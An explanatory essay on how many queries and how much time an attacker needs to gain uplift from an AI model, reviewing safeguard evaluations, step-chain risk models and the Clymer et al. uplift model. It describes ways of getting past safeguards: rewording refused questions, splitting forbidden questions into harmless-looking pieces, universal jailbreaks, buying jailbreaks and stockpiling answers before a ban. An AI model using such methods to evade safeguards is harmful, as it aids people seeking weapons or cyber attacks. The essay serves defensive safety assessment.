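# How Many Queries and How Much Time an Attacker Needs to Gain Uplift from an AI Model

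## What is counted: uplift, queries and time

An attacker may use an AI model to help him break into a network, run a fraud or make a weapon. *Uplift* is the help that leaves him better placed than he would have been without the model. Much of what the model tells him doesn't count, because he could have found it in a library or with a search engine. Uplift may come with the first answer or only after weeks of them, so besides its size, it matters how many useful answers he has to get and how much time he needs to get them and act on them.

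The companies that run the models have a practical reason to ask how many queries and how much time uplift takes. They protect their models with safeguards (training to refuse, classifiers that screen messages, monitoring, account bans) and cut off misusers when they find them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from cyber operations to biological misuse. But a banned user still has the answers he has already read. If a developer finds a misuser on his ninth day, it needs to know how much nine days of answers helped him. The ninth day is early if his project needs months of advice, but too late if the first reply contained the one thing he lacked.

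Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, face the same problem when they ask how fast a developer must repair a broken safeguard. They reason that a month is fast enough if an attacker has to spend months, but too slow if the attacker can cause large-scale harm in a few days.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much an AI model raises an attacker's chance of success, or how much time it saves, compared with what the same person could do with a stated *baseline*, such as the internet alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Usage varies, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists definitions that contradict one another: the research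 organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance; the UK's AI Safety Institute applied the term to bad actors and harmful tasks; and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the improvement of one model version over another.

Even when the definition of uplift is fixed, the figure depends on the baseline. Suppose 100 beginners attempt a task with a new model and 30 succeed. The numbers below are also invented.

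| Baseline | Successes per 100 with the baseline | Successes per 100 with the new model | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook | 5 | 30 | 25 | 6.0 |
| Internet search | 20 | 30 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Internet search and an older AI model | 25 | 30 | 5 | 1.2 |

One could accurately call this model either a sixfold multiplier or a marginal improvement. Most researchers choose something like the middle row. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites a definition that compares a model with "status quo tools", such as internet search. The status quo now includes AI, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker.

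A moving baseline measures what a developer's new model adds to the help already available, but it misses the cumulative gain. If each of six successive models adds five points to the one before, no single release looks alarming, and only a frozen baseline shows that the attacker is thirty points better off by the end.

The baseline can also be a person's own earlier work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Amazon for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, distinguishes between help with writing a plan from scratch ("generative" uplift) and help with improving an existing plan ("revisionist" uplift). To measure revisionist uplift, one group plans without the model on the first day and revises with it on the second. No group spends the second day without the model,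 so this comparison can't separate the model's help from the effect of an extra day's work.

Of the last two columns of the table, Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, because it has no units and can be compared across tasks. When the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable. In a small trial, though, a zero may only mean that nobody in a group of twenty happened to succeed. A ratio of success rates also has a ceiling, because no success rate can exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that should worry a safety researcher, but no model can reach it if more than one person in five succeeds unaided.

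### When uplift is meaningful

By the definition above, a model that corrects the spelling in an attack plan has provided uplift, but too little to justify restricting the model. The literature has three ways to define when uplift is large enough to matter.

The most direct measure of uplift is how much more often a group with the model succeeds in a trial than a control group doing the same task without it. Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" when the difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it, and large enough to matter. Nobody builds the weapon in such a trial, so experts who don't know which group wrote a plan estimate success by rating its steps for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of working.

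Researchers disagree about how certain a trial's result must be. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to detect a worrying effect 95% of the time, and accept the customary 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none. *Principles and Guidelines* sets that risk at 0.5% for any new causal claim. A result that would arise by chance 2% of the time therefore counts as evidence of uplift under the first standard but not the second. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for such studies, arguing that regulators and designers do not face a single go-or-stop decision. It recommends a full description of how the help worked instead. This approach has clear merit for studying how many answers and hours an attacker needs, because a significance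 test gives only a yes or a no, not a number of answers or hours.

A second way is to ask whether a model has crossed a capability threshold that its developer set in advance. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, applies to a model with "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The threshold covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

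CB-1 does not define "significantly" with a number. Anthropic faced the same problem in April 2026 with its separate threshold for novel weapons, which then used the same phrase. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, many models already give significant help because they make people more productive, but it had something much larger in mind. By July, the company had rewritten the novel-weapons threshold to depend on whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts. CB-1 kept the old wording. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic grants that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and treats the model as though it does. CB-1 does not specify a number of exchanges, but the system card says that Anthropic's tests concern help through long tasks with many steps, rather than a single prompt and response.

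The third measure is expected harm. Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the difference between the harm expected in a year with the model available and the harm expected without it, and they build a formal model to estimate this from hours and requests. This measure can give a very different result from a trial. Suppose that a hundred people a year attempt an attack that would kill ten thousand, and that a model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. That increase adds 2,000 expected deaths a year, but a trial would need thousands of participants in each group to detect it. By contrast, a trial of moderate size would clearly show the effect of a model that raised the success rate of some petty fraud from 40% to 60%, but the added harm would be far below a threshold for catastrophe. A claim about whether uplift is meaningful is therefore hard to use without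 knowing which measure it relies on.

### Queries, requests, tokens and calls

The units for the amount of help are just as easy to confuse, and they can give very different figures for the same project. In a harmless example, a beginner spends four weeks learning gel electrophoresis, a classroom technique that uses an electric current to pull pieces of DNA through a slab of gel and sort them by length. She can use a teaching laboratory two afternoons a week and has a chatbot at home.

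A *query* is one message sent to a model. She sends 60 in the month. Some contain three questions, and others repeat a question because the first reply was too vague. The 60 queries contain 25 distinct questions, and she gets usable answers to 20 of them.

If her project were a dangerous one, those 20 answers would be *fulfilled requests*, meaning harmful questions that the model has usefully answered, however many queries that took. Counting fulfilled requests is more informative than counting queries, because an attacker who rewords one question forty times has sent forty queries but may have learned only one thing. It is also harder, since somebody has to judge each answer. Clymer and colleagues grade answers on a scale from 0, no help, to 1, as helpful as the same model would be with its safeguards removed. The scale measures only what the safeguards let through, so an answer can score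 1 and still be useless if the model knows little about the subject.

*Tokens* are the fragments of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, that a model reads and writes, and developers commonly charge by the token. The beginner and her chatbot exchange perhaps 40,000 tokens. The figure would be higher if it included the earlier parts of each conversation, which the model processes again with every new message. Token counts measure the volume of text and are a poor guide to how much the model helped. A long reply about laboratory safety uses far more tokens than the one sentence that told her the salt solution around the gel was too dilute.

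A *model call* is a single run of the model on a single input. In ordinary chat each query triggers one call, so the distinction matters mainly for an *agent*, a model that carries out many steps with tools after one instruction. In her fourth week the beginner gives an agent a file of measurements and asks for the lengths of her DNA fragments and a graph. The agent makes 35 calls to open the file, write a short program, correct an error in it and draw the graph. Her month therefore comes to 60 queries and 94 model calls. Counting calls as queries would overstate her own work on the graph task, for which she typed only one sentence.

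### Active, elapsed and evasion time

Her *active time*, the time she spends working with the model, is six hours over ten sessions. Her *elapsed time*, from the first query to the first clean gel, is 28 days, so her active time is less than 1% of it. The rest includes sixteen hours in the laboratory, a week's wait for a stain to arrive by post, and a failed gel that she has to repeat.

So a faster model might do little for her. Halving her active time would save three hours out of four weeks, whereas a single warning that prevented the failed gel would have saved several days, because the laboratory is open only twice a week. The same holds for an attacker whose project involves physical work. Studies that report only hours at the keyboard leave out most of what determines when he finishes. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by counting the time a person spends on the whole project. In their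 scheme, a novice has made a "misuse attempt" only once he has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

*Evasion time* is the time a person spends getting past a model's safeguards rather than working on the project itself. It should be zero for the beginner. But suppose her stain is toxic and a filter wrongly flags her question about it as a question about poison. She rewords the question for twenty minutes and gets her answer on the fifth attempt. That counts as five queries, one answer and twenty minutes of evasion time. Clymer and colleagues add evasion time to the time the project would have taken with a model that never refused. An attacker may have to spend this time on every question, or only once if he finds a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable method that gets the model to answer nearly any harmful request in a domain.

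Uplift is the difference between how the beginner did with the chatbot and how she would have done with a textbook and a search engine, so none of these counts measures it alone. If she took four weeks with the chatbot and would have needed seven without it, the chatbot saved her three weeks.

### One answer or many

If the developer had closed her account on the ninth day, after eight of the twenty useful answers, she might already have had most of her three weeks' saving or almost none of it, depending on how the help was spread over the answers. *Single-answer uplift* comes from one response and is complete once the person has read it. *Accumulating uplift* builds up over many responses, usually across several sessions. If the diluted solution was her only real obstacle, the sentence about it helped her more than everything else that month, and she would have lost little if her account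 had been closed a day later. If every gel raised a new problem, closing the account on the ninth day would have deprived her of most of the help. Real projects can involve both kinds of uplift, and help can accumulate steadily or in jumps.

Researchers have several kinds of evidence, none of which records everything. In desk-based trials, participants write plans or solve problems for some hours or days, with a control group. Researchers can log each query, but the result is a document. In laboratory trials, participants do the experiments, so the elapsed time includes failed attempts and waiting, as it would in a real attempt. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards, records how long evasion takes and which requests the model fulfills. It rarely includes a baseline, which Vaccaro and colleagues criticize, and it tends to stop once the model produces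 the harmful text, before anyone has tried to use it. Tests of agents in simulated cyber attacks count steps, calls and tokens, and involve little human time.

Records of real misuse are the only evidence in which both the attacker's intent and the time taken are real. They have no control group, so they cannot show how the same person would have done without the model. They also leave out anyone the developer failed to catch, and developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 threat report are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical misuse.

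## When one answer is enough and when help has to build up

How much help a banned user keeps depends on how his chance of success rose with each useful answer. It can rise along four basic curves. The examples below illustrate them with invented figures for four people with harmless projects, each of whom gets twenty useful answers from a chatbot.

| Project | No answers | 5 answers | 10 answers | 15 answers | 20 answers |
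|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking a loaf that rises | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Naming the capital of a country drawn at random from twenty | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Getting a form with twenty boxes accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Beating a friend at chess | 10% | 45% | 55% | 58% | 60% |

The baker's loaves fail because he mixes the yeast with water hot enough to kill it. He learns this from the seventh answer, so his curve jumps there and is flat everywhere else. The quiz player learns one capital per answer, so her curve rises steadily. The applicant stays at zero until his last answer because the office rejects any form with an empty box. The chess player gains most from the early answers, where he learns to stop giving pieces away, and then his curve levels off.

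A ban after ten answers would come too late to affect the baker. It would prevent half of the quiz player's gain and only a tenth of the chess player's. The applicant would have gained nothing yet, but he would keep the ten boxes he had filled in and need only ten more answers from somewhere else. So an attacker may have learned something even while his curve is flat, and he may be only one answer short of a gain.

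### Projects as chains of steps

Which curve an attacker is on depends largely on how his project is put together. Most serious attacks need several things to go right in turn. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model a cyber attack as a sequence of phases that must all succeed. They give each phase a probability of success, on the condition that every earlier phase has succeeded, and multiply:

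P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which proposes a way to score model-written instructions for biological weapons, uses the same product but groups the steps by type. A type with n steps that each succeed with probability p contributes pⁿ, so a long series of steps often fails even when every step is easy. Twenty steps all succeed only 12% of the time if each has a 0.9 chance of success, and 36% of the time if each has a 0.95 chance.

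If an attack requires five steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. If the attacker gets one useful answer about each step, and each answer raises that step's chance of success from 50% to 60%, the attack succeeds 7.8% of the time, about 2.5 times as often. Each answer multiplies the overall chance by only 1.2, but it multiplies a larger number than the answer before it did. The first answer therefore adds 0.6 percentage points and the fifth adds 1.3.

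A single answer can help more when the chain has a bottleneck. Suppose four steps each succeed 50% of the time and the fifth succeeds only 20% of the time, for an overall chance of 1.25%. If one answer raises the fifth step's chance to 80%, the overall chance rises to 5%. This is a fourfold increase, compared with 2.5-fold from five answers spread over five middling steps.

The same arithmetic produces both the applicant's curve and the chess player's. The attacker's overall chance is the product of his chances at each step, so if he has no chance at three of the steps without help, it stays at zero until he has an answer for all three. Physical work often sets a ceiling on that overall chance. If the model can make four steps nearly certain but can't help with the fifth, which succeeds one time in twenty, his overall chance can never pass 5%, however many answers he collects.

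Bottlenecks also depend on the attacker as well as the project. An expert who passes four steps with probability 0.9 and the fifth with probability 0.2 succeeds 13% of the time. If one answer raises the weak step to 0.8, the expert succeeds 52% of the time. For a novice with a chance of 0.2 at all five steps, the same answer raises the chance of success from 0.03% to 0.13%. Both chances quadruple, but only the expert becomes much more dangerous. The novice would need similar help with all five steps to reach 33%.

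Researchers have disagreed about whether a tool that eases several steps, without deciding any of them, contributes to biological risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a protein-design model, argues that it does. The paper relies on a mathematical result by Sandberg and Nelson (2020) that if biological attacks and attackers follow a power law (many small ones and a few very large), making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. The paper estimates, by subjective judgement, that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps in a standard chain. The calculation above supports the principle, but the effect depends on how much the tool helps at each step as well as how many steps it eases. Improving four steps by 20% each roughly doubles the attacker's chance of success, while improving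 them by 1% each raises it by about 4%.

### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities is exact if each one is conditional on success at the earlier steps. It goes wrong when researchers measure each step on a fresh group of people and multiply the results as though the steps were independent.

Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step with probability 0.9, while the other half pass each with probability 0.1. Testing any one step would give an average pass rate of 0.5, and multiplying that rate across all five steps gives an estimated success rate of 3.1%. But the skilled half complete all five steps 59% of the time and the others almost never do, so about 30% of all attackers succeed, nearly ten times the estimate. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out correlation between stages and does not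 adjust its step probabilities to the attacker's level.

One answer can also help with several steps. A cook who confuses teaspoons with tablespoons will spoil every course of a dinner, and one correction helps with all of them. If a single explanation raised the chance of success at each of the five steps from 0.5 to 0.6, the attacker would get the whole 2.5-fold gain from one answer, even though the gain might have seemed to require several.

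Dependence between steps can also hurt the attacker, because a bad answer at an early step may ruin a later one. Experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic reported that it gave speculative predictions with the same confidence as established protocol steps, and that it tended to elaborate on flawed ideas when it should have challenged them. With a model like that, an attacker's chance of success can fall as he gets more answers, which none of the four curves allows for.

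A decisive answer is worth less when the attacker has other routes. An intruder may get into a network with a deceptive message or through a software flaw, and he needs only one of them to work. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of two routes works as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the chances that each route works. If the message works 50% of the time and the flaw 20%, he gets in 60% of the time. An answer that raises the flaw's chance from 20% to 80% raises his overall chance to 90%. That is only 1.5 times his original chance, whereas the same improvement quadrupled the chance in a chain with a single route.

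How much an answer helps also depends on whether the person could succeed by retrying. If a step fails through bad luck four times in five, he has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, so a good answer mainly saves him time. If it fails because he doesn't know something, he will fail the same way on every attempt, so the answer helps far more.

### Harmless answers that add up

Safeguards commonly judge one message or one conversation at a time, which works poorly if the harm lies in the combination. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what an attacker learns from all his exchanges together. Their measure, *impermissible information leakage*, compares his confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the exchanges:

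leakage = p(after) × log [ p(after) / p(before) ]

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become, and the factor in front gives less weight to gains that leave him mostly ignorant. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as a hundred times more leakage because an attacker who is 0.9% sure still has almost no idea.

Glukhov and colleagues then prove a limit on how fast leakage can accumulate. If a safeguard limits the expected leakage from each answer to ε, then k answers together leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the answers. Leakage grows at most in proportion to the number of answers when that term is zero, but when it is large, answers that are worthless separately can reveal everything together. For example, suppose one digit of a padlock code is the last digit of the sum of two random digits.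 A thief needs both random digits to work out the code digit and learns nothing about it from either one alone, so a filter that judged each separately would let both through.

The same limit shows why a developer can't rely only on making each answer safe. If a hundred answers together are to leak no more than the single worst answer would have leaked, each may leak only a hundredth of that amount, even if the answers are independent. One safeguard in the paper limits leakage by returning blank replies at random. To meet this target, it would have to leave 99 in 100 questions unanswered, and legitimate users asking about the same subject would lose 99% of the model's value. Developers therefore have good reason to track what an account has received over time and to ban it when the total becomes worrying.

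Leakage measures what an attacker learns from one model, even if he could have learned it elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues ran their experiments on questions from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions directly, so an attacker would not need to assemble those answers from fragments.

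Brown and colleagues argue that a guarded model adds uplift mainly on hard tasks, because for easy ones an attacker can search the web or use a weaker open model that doesn't refuse. To measure uplift, they therefore needed questions that were too hard for weak models and that guarded models would refuse to answer. They had a model write thousands of candidates and kept a question only if several strong models agreed on its answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% passed, leaving fifty multiple-choice questions in biology. Brown and colleagues also made fifteen more in cybersecurity.

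A weak model then played the attacker. For each question, it could query a guarded model up to twelve times, asking narrower questions that looked harmless individually, and it combined the replies into a final answer. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. The weak model answered 50.6% correctly with GPT-5's help. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the guarded model, the figures were 3.0% and 46.0%.

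Only part of that was uplift from the guarded model. In a control test, the weak model answered the narrower questions itself and scored about 28% to 33%, not far above guessing. GPT-5 therefore added roughly twenty percentage points, and the attacker still got half of the questions wrong.

The gain also depended on how capable the attacker's own model was. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, scored 73% on its own, and help from GPT-5 did not raise that score. The gains were smaller in cybersecurity, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of those questions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would change both the attacker's baseline and the help available.

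The attacker in Brown and colleagues' test needed many answers because of the safeguards. A multiple-choice question has one answer, so a model that didn't refuse would have given all the help at once. On questions that a strong model would answer directly, Brown and colleagues found that asking in pieces lowered the score. In a project with many steps, an attacker would need many answers even from a model with no safeguards, because each step raises new questions. The benchmark measures only the need for many answers that safeguards create, and it counts model calls made by a program, so it gives no figure for a person's time.

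### Long assistance and the decisive answer

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says that its biological tests mainly study long, multi-step help rather than single prompts and responses. It says the processes involved require a lot of knowledge and skill, are prone to failure, and often have many bottlenecks. Benchmarks made up of single questions can miss this kind of help, so developers also run trials in which people work with a model for hours or days.

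One of those trials shows how little a single correction may help. Biologists wrote plans for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and nobody produced a complete plan. A plan with four fatal errors would still fail if the model corrected one of them.

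But a single answer or artefact, such as a working program, can sometimes remove the decisive obstacle. Anthropic allowed for this when it asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview's help with catastrophic weapons from 0 to 4, reserving the top grade for "rare, crucial insights" that few experts could provide. None of them gave a 4. That is decent evidence that this model did not supply such insights in biology or chemistry, though the experts could explore only so many problems, and a later model might do better. A rare insight would most help a skilled team with one gap in its knowledge, like the expert whose chance rose from 13% to 52%.

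Most experts instead gave a 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. They said the model could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. That saving still comes from a series of answers.

The case that one answer can be enough is much stronger for cyber attacks, because the answer can be the tool itself. Someone who receives working code can test it within minutes and run copies of it against many targets without understanding it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit *zero-day* vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. One fulfilled request for such an exploit would let the user skip a step that used to take rare skill, even if the agent made thousands of model calls to produce it. OpenAI built this idea into its safety framework, whose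 "High" threshold for cyber capability, which Anterola and colleagues quote, applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

An exploit is rarely a whole attack. The attacker may still have to move through the network and avoid detection, and the exploit loses much of its value once the vendor patches the flaw. How much a single exploit helps depends on whether the attacker, or an agent working for them, can carry out the other steps.

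The two views therefore apply to different harms and different people. The view that help has to build up is strongest for a novice who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. Much of his work is physical, he can learn some of it only by practice, and many of his questions won't occur to him until an attempt fails, so he couldn't ask them all on the first day even if the model would answer. The view that one answer can be enough is strongest when the attacker lacks only a piece of information or code and can quickly check whether the answer works. This is true of much cybercrime and, more rarely, of an expert weapons team stuck on a single problem.

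Mass fraud fits neither description well, because no single message is decisive and none depends on the others. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. A swindler who can already write a convincing message may use a model to write more of them, which raises the number of attempts without changing the other two terms. His gain rises steadily with the number of messages, and a ban stops him from generating more.

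## A model that turns queries and hours into risk

A developer can measure how long testers take to get past its safeguards, but it can't tell from that figure alone whether the safeguards are good enough. Four hours of evasion per answer might deter nearly everyone who wants to misuse the AI or hardly anyone, depending on how many answers a project needs and how long people will keep trying. The "uplift model" by Clymer and colleagues combines these quantities into an estimate of yearly harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the model as one way, though not the only way, to connect safeguard tests with decisions about releasing an AI assistant.

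The paper describes a hypothetical developer and uses example numbers, not measurements of real attackers, so it is useful for showing which numbers a developer would need and how to combine them.

### What goes into the uplift model

The uplift model concerns novices who try to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer needs seven quantities and calculates an eighth from them.

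| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts in a year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| T | Time a person invests in an attempt, with probability density f_T(t) | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the assistant's capabilities |
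| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total evasion time for r requests | Red-teaming |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with a guarded assistant | Calculated |

T is a distribution because some people give up after three weeks and others persist for a year. E(r) varies too, because some people are better than others at getting past safeguards.

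To estimate E(r), the developer gives skilled testers a set of harmful requests and records the total time they have spent on evasion each time they fulfill one. Because account bans would keep interrupting this work, Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the testers' accounts open and adding time to their scores whenever the system would have banned them. A second group of testers measures how long it takes to get a new account. If that takes three days and a tester would have lost two accounts, the tester's evasion time goes up by six days.

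### From hours to expected harm

The calculation starts with the harm expected in a year if nobody had the assistant:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral runs over every possible length of an attempt, from zero upwards. It weights the chance of success at each length by the share of people who persist that long, which gives the average chance of success. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes in a year, and multiplying by D turns successes into harm. The formula for a guarded assistant has the same form:

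R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

Uplift is the difference, U = R_post − R_none.

The paper prints p_pre instead of p_none in the first formula, which must be a slip. Clymer and colleagues define R_none as the risk with no assistant, and p_none would otherwise appear nowhere in the calculation. The printed formula would compare a guarded assistant with an unguarded one. Safeguards in this model can only slow an attacker down, so uplift could never be positive, even for an assistant with weak safeguards.

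The remaining problem is to find p_post, which the developer derives from p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A person with an unguarded assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. With a guarded assistant, he needs E(r) more days to make the same requests. By then he has had the same help, so the equation gives him the same chance of success. Safeguards therefore delay when he reaches a given chance of success, but they don't lower the chance he can eventually reach.

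### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A novice's project needs 60 fulfilled requests, and he makes three a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant. If he needs four extra hours to get each request past safeguards, he spends an extra 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour days, and the project takes 50 days. If he instead spends one day finding a universal jailbreak that works for all 60 requests, the project takes 21 days.

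To estimate risk from these times, suppose 100 people a year make an attempt. Seventy of them give up after 20 days, twenty after 50 days and ten after 100 days. Each day of work raises a person's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points without an assistant and by 0.1 points with an unguarded one.

| Time invested | People | No assistant | Unguarded | Guarded, 4 hours per request | Guarded, jailbreak found in a day |
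|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 70 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 50 days | 20 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 100 days | 10 | 2% | 10% | 4% | 9.9% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.68 | 3.40 | 1.36 | 3.30 |

A person has a 2% chance of success once he has 60 answers, which takes 20 days with the unguarded assistant and 50 days with the guarded one. The safeguards cut uplift by three quarters, from 2.72 expected successes a year to 0.68. The universal jailbreak brings it back to 2.62. If each success would kill 1,000 people, the jailbreak raises uplift from 680 expected deaths a year to 2,620.

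An average evasion time could easily hide this danger. The person who found the jailbreak spent eight hours on his first request and none on the other 59, for an average of eight minutes. A developer that stopped its test after the first request would record eight hours per request and conclude that its safeguards were twice as strong as the ones that took four hours to evade each time.

The linking equation also gives unrealistic results when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took four days per request, a person would have fewer than 12 answers after 50 days, and the equation would give him a 0.4% chance of success, compared with 1% for someone who never used the assistant. A real attacker would give up on the assistant and use a search engine, so the developer should never let p_post fall below p_none.

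### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind these formulas. They concede that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are harder to make conservative than others.

The two-week minimum for a misuse attempt assumes that no novice could cause large-scale harm faster. At three requests a day, two weeks allows 42 requests. The minimum is a placeholder, and it understates the risk if it is too long, because a novice who succeeded in three days would add nothing to the total. Two weeks is plausible for a project with a lot of laboratory work, but much less plausible for a cyber attack in which an agent writes and tests the code. A developer could make the minimum conservative by setting it so short that no novice could beat it, but would have to keep lowering it as assistants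 improved.

The figure of three requests a day is also a placeholder. In the hypothetical safety case, experts judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three fulfilled requests a day, which helps justify how the developer tests its safeguards. In normal use, the developer retrains them every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. During testing, it also retrains them after every third fulfilled request, so that a tester can't use one jailbreak to get through the whole list in an afternoon. This is fair only if a real novice would also stop at three requests a day. If a novice could use ten answers a day, the test would overstate the novice's evasion time.

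Clymer and colleagues advise developers to set the daily number of requests at an upper bound. That is cautious for the retraining rule but can make the linking equation less cautious. Suppose experts estimate that a project takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant. At three requests a day, the project contains 60 requests, and evasion at four hours each adds 30 days. At six a day, it contains 120 requests, and evasion adds 60 days, so doubling the daily number doubles the estimated delay from the same safeguards. But if the project still needs only 60 requests and the novice simply works faster, doubling the number shortens the guarded project from 50 days to 40. The developer has to know whether a higher number means more requests per project or faster work, and logs of what novices ask in laboratory trials are a better guide to that than expert judgement.

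The assumption most likely to understate the risk is that the assistant affects only how long an attempt takes. The formulas allow for some variety in how it helps, because p_pre can exceed p_none by any amount at any time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems let novices find and contextualise relevant information faster than internet searches alone. They can also help novices troubleshoot laboratory errors, including by live video and audio. Such help might get a novice past a fault he would never have solved by searching for longer, and experts could raise p_pre to reflect this.

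The formulas leave out any effect the assistant has on how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage they do. Suppose the guarded assistant makes the project look feasible enough that 200 people a year attempt it instead of 100. In the worked example, expected successes rise from 1.36 to 2.72, and uplift triples from 0.68 to 2.04. Doubling a in both formulas would not correct for this, because it would also double the expected successes without the assistant and give an uplift of only 1.36.

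Money can replace time as well. Clymer and colleagues have their developer buy jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the strength of safeguards as the estimated dollar cost of finding a reusable universal jailbreak. A measure based only on hours would miss an attacker who pays someone else to do the work.

Another assumption is that a person makes the same requests, in the same order, to a guarded assistant as to an unguarded one. Someone who had to spend four hours on each answer would probably save the assistant for questions he couldn't answer elsewhere. If he needed it for only 10 of the 60 requests and could look up the rest just as quickly in books, evasion would add 5 days to his project instead of 30. The test design partly offsets this, because testers can start with the easiest requests and attackers often can't.

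The last two assumptions are that attempts are independent and arrive at a steady rate. Even if attempts are linked, the expected number of successes is still the sum of everyone's individual chances. The danger is that one person might publish a universal jailbreak, which would cut everyone's evasion time at once and might also encourage new attempts.

### When the safeguards fail

Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure of this kind. Their program spreads the start dates of attempts evenly over the simulated period. Until the jailbreak appears, each person's chance of success rises along the guarded curve. The program then finds the point on the unguarded curve with the same chance and moves the person along that curve from there. For each day, it weights everyone's chance by the probability that an attempt ends that day, adds up the results and converts the total into a yearly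 rate of harm.

In the worked example, a person who is 20 days into his attempt when the safeguards fail has 24 answers and a 0.8% chance of success, the same as a user without safeguards after eight days. Thirty days later he has 114 answers and a 3.8% chance, compared with 2% if the safeguards had held. However, the paper's pseudo-code counts the progress from before the failure twice, so his chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.6% as soon as the safeguards failed. If the actual program does the same, it overstates the risk after a failure.

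In the simulation, risk passed the acceptable threshold three months after the safeguards failed. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer takes one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it would act in time. Neither figure is evidence about real attackers, because they call the one-month response arbitrary and the three months depend on example settings. They conservatively treat broken safeguards as no protection, but they also assume that the jailbreak leads to no new attempts.

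At three requests a day, each person can make at most 90 useful requests during a 30-day response. Someone who started the 60-request project above on the day of the failure would finish ten days before the repair. A 30-day response is therefore safe only if dangerous projects need many more than 90 useful requests, or if so few people would succeed within the month that the risk stays acceptable.

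The limit of 90 also holds only if the attacker can't stockpile answers. If, on the first afternoon, he asked every question he could foresee and saved the answers, the repair would block only the questions that came up later, when something went wrong.

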